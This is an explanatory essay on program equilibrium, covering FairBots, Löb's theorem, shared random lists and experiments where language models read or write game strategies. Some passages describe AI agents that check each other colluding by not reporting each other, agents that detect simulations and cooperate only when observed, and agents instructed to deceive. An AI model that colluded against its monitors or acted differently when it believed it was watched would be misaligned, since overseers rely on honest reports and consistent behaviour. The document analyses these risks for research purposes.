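The ε-grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot because it sometimes cooperates without checking its opponent. The proof-based FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. The paper's FairBot meets this standard as long as its proof system proves only true statements, so it loses nothing to exploitation.

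### Löb's theorem and the price of proof

Two proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem bound to get stuck, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has a blind move to start from. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists considered the question in his presence and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he did.

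The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A sound system can therefore prove this premise only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the premise seems to express only trust in the system's own proofs.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever a proof of P exists, so anyone who reads the code can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of P. Both copies find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the argument also covers FairBots written in different programming languages, and even some that use different proof systems.

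Their FairBot is an idealisation, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs before giving up. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters. He proves a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and two of his FairBots cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If k is too small, both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3, but DefectBot still gains nothing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises the theory of such limited programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

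In exchange for this safety, FairBot can cooperate only with programs it can prove something about. Cooper and colleagues warn that such proofs may be difficult or impossible for a large neural network. If FairBot finds no proof, it defects even against an opponent that would have returned its cooperation, and its owner loses 2. At ε = 0.05, the ε-grounded bot loses only 0.05 against each DefectBot, so it is the better choice unless its owner expects more than 40 DefectBots for every cooperative opponent about which FairBot would find no proof.

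Filan and Oesterheld both read the proofs as a model of agents that have good grounds, though not necessarily proof, for their beliefs about each other. Filan does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

### When one program proves and the other simulates

Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that the two kinds of FairBot cooperate with each other. Let P now be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot". If there is a proof of P, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates blindly or copies the proof-based program's action. This proves that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is provable by Löb's theorem.

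Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a variant that makes the argument even shorter. Their program searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, that conditional follows directly from the code, without Löb's theorem.

Against a proof-based program, the ε-grounded program makes at most one call, which starts a proof search, and the result would be the same at ε = 0. Its owner needs the blind move only against opponents that simulate, but it lowers her expected payoff whenever she meets a DefectBot. The owner of the proof-based program loses nothing to DefectBot, so two players who choose different methods can cooperate with each other but lose different amounts to DefectBot.

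### One list of random numbers for everyone

When a program simulates two or more opponents, the calls multiply faster than a small ε can end them. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always work. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which Alice can punish either Bob or Carol. If she simulates only Bob and he defects, she cannot tell whether he defected first or was punishing Carol.

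Their solution is a list of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program finds the first number below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, and gives them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the top. For example, if ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, the first number below ε is fourth, so each program simulates all the players with a shortened list.

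| List that the programs receive | Simulated round | What every program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | One | Acts blindly |
| 0.81, 0.04, … | Two | Simulates round one |
| 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Three | Simulates rounds one and two |
| 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Four (the actual match) | Simulates rounds one to three |

Every branch ends at 0.04, however many players there are. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her to by punishing her. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must get more than 1.

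A program still makes a blind move when the top number is below ε. It has no earlier round to examine, and a cooperative program cooperates, so DefectBot still gains 3ε on average.

The shared list also lets an opponent know exactly when the blind move will happen, so she could submit a program that defects only then. But the blind round is also round one of every longer simulation, so her defection shows up there too. If the other program copies her last move, she gains 1 with probability ε and loses 3 with probability ε(1−ε), when the actual match is round two. At ε = 0.05 she averages about 2.91 instead of 3. Against a program that keeps defecting after any defection, she would average at most 1.15.

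Filan objects that there are many public sources of random numbers, so the players would have to agree on which one to use and how. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback that the original ε-grounded FairBot does not have. If the players choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but the exact correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

### Why private randomness is harder to police

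Without a shared list of random numbers, each program uses its own in its simulations. If Alice's program defects 10% of the time, Bob's simulation may show a defection when Carol's does not, and neither shows what Alice's program will do in the actual match. Both simulations show a defection only 1% of the time, which matters if it takes two players to punish her.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one runs off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer is not enough. If one pirate runs off 10% of the time and the others respond with lawyers, she averages about 10.39.

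The others could respond by defecting too. If even one of them defects in a match where she cooperates, she gets nothing, so this deters her from defecting occasionally. It does not deter her from defecting often, because the rules let the first two pirates in numerical order keep 14 each. If she defects three quarters of the time, she averages 10.75 against lawyers and 10.66 against pirates who also defect. Both averages exceed 10, so these programs cannot sustain cooperation among the three.

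Cooper and colleagues also prove that no other purely simulation-based programs can recover the full range of equilibria in all games without shared randomness. They can recover it in additively separable games, such as the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Players may also have private information that their code does not reveal. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country whose rival wrongly believes its army is weak and makes it a poor offer. Inspections would prove the army's strength and could avert a war, but would also expose a weak point to attack. The paper's programs disclose such information only to programs that will do their part in the agreed outcome, and they punish all others. This extends Oesterheld's approach to private information and to more than two players, in equilibria where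 no player can gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

### Language models that read strategies

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could describe language models whose "programs" are prompts written by people. Oesterheld told Filan that an opponent might know the prompt but not the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. He regards this as a program game with partial information. Recent experiments have mostly tested whether models can read a strategy, which would let an agent judge its opponent without running it.

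Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones. The tested models made significantly more mistakes on programs that use randomness, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

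The same researchers had agents based on Kimi-K2 write programs to play ten-round games. The agents saw each other's code and rewrote their own, repeating this process ten times. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In an evolutionary simulation based on the results, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and later relied more on past play. Because the agents could retaliate from round to round, these results are weak evidence about one-shot games.

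Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decided whether the first would share 60 units equally with the second or take everything. "Mirror", which shares with those who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. "Generous", which always shares, scored 48.1, and "Selfish", which always takes, came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

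When Mirror meets its copy, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, just as every x satisfies x = x for the one-line program that only copies. The model that judged the game chose sharing, so Mirror cooperated with its copy without a blind move, and it gave Selfish nothing. Glass attributes the choice to that model, so agents that rely on different judges could not count on it. Temptation was also weaker than in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, because receiving a share was worth about five times what a player gave up by sharing, rather than three times.

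Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, in equilibrium and in simulated evolution. They see this as a potential danger, because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check each other. If two agents would both do better by not reporting each other, cooperation between them is collusion. A designer who wants reliable reports would then have reason to limit what the agents can learn about each other.

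### Running an agent whose weights are hidden

None of these experiments tests an ε-grounded FairBot built on a language model, but the theory's assumptions suggest where one could fail. Simulating an opponent requires only being able to run it, so simulation can still be possible when the weights are hidden. For example, the opponent's owner could let others query her agent through an online service. But she would control the service's answers, and could make it cooperate in simulations while her agent defects in the match.

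The agent might also recognise a simulation on its own. Oesterheld's proof assumes that a simulated program receives the same input as in the actual match, but a real agent might notice the wrong date or a bank account that never changes. Let s be the probability that an agent that defects in the match cooperates in the simulation. The bot then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)s. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this is also the bot's expected loss compared with mutual defection.

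| s | Own loss at ε = 0.05 | Own loss as ε approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even if only one simulation in ten is misleading, it costs the bot more than its blind move does. Reducing ε cannot repair this.

A player could also publish one program and deploy another. This defeats the proof-based FairBot too, because its proof concerns the published code. Its loss is zero only if the opponent actually runs that code. Smart contracts, which Cooper and colleagues mention as a possible application, come closer to guaranteeing this, since a blockchain executes the published code. A company that shows its agent's prompt gives no such guarantee, and it could change the underlying model without changing the prompt.

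Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent may cooperate in one run and defect in the next. On average this is not a problem for the bot, since it copies each action as often as the opponent takes it. Randomness matters more if the programmer leaves the blind move to the model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so both need to be unpredictable. When Qwen3.8 27B could reason before answering, it chose one option 2.3% of the time where the equilibrium was 25%, and 1.6% where it was 12.5%. With access to a randomiser, the rates rose to 19.7% and 8.5%.

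The models may have aimed for the wrong probabilities, so these errors do not show how well they would follow an instruction to cooperate blindly 5% of the time. But a model that never cooperated blindly would never end a chain of simulations with its copy, and one that cooperated blindly 20% of the time would lose four times as much to DefectBot as one that did so 5% of the time. It is safer to draw the random number in ordinary code and call the model only if the draw does not select blind cooperation.

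Shared randomness would require more control over how a model samples. The programs of Cooper and colleagues can punish an opponent for using private random numbers, and a language model's ordinary sampling would count as doing so. The model would have to take its random numbers from the shared list, and anyone simulating it would need to be able to set them.

### Many matches and one very large loss

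An AI agent may play far more often than a person would. At ε = 0.01, an agent that meets 1,000 DefectBots a day cooperates blindly with about ten of them. Its average loss per match is still only 0.01, but the chance of at least one blind cooperation is 63% after 100 such matches, and an attacker who can easily retry can keep playing until one happens.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and ε = 0.01, an ε-grounded FairBot's own loss ε(P−S) is only 0.01 for each match with DefectBot. Suppose instead that cooperating means giving the other agent access to a company's systems, and that a defector would use it to do enough damage to lower S to −10,000. If the other payoffs stay the same, the loss rises to about 100 per match. In a population of DefectBots and ε-grounded FairBots, FairBot then outscores DefectBot only if DefectBots make up less than about 1.9% of the population. With S = 0, that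 limit is above 99%.

Two copies of the bot are still a program equilibrium for every ε up to 2/3, because the equilibrium condition concerns what an opponent can gain by defecting, and the damage to the victim does not add to that gain. To bring the bot's own loss back down to 0.01, the programmer would need an ε of about one in a million. At one second per call, two copies that ran their simulations in full would then take more than eleven days on average.
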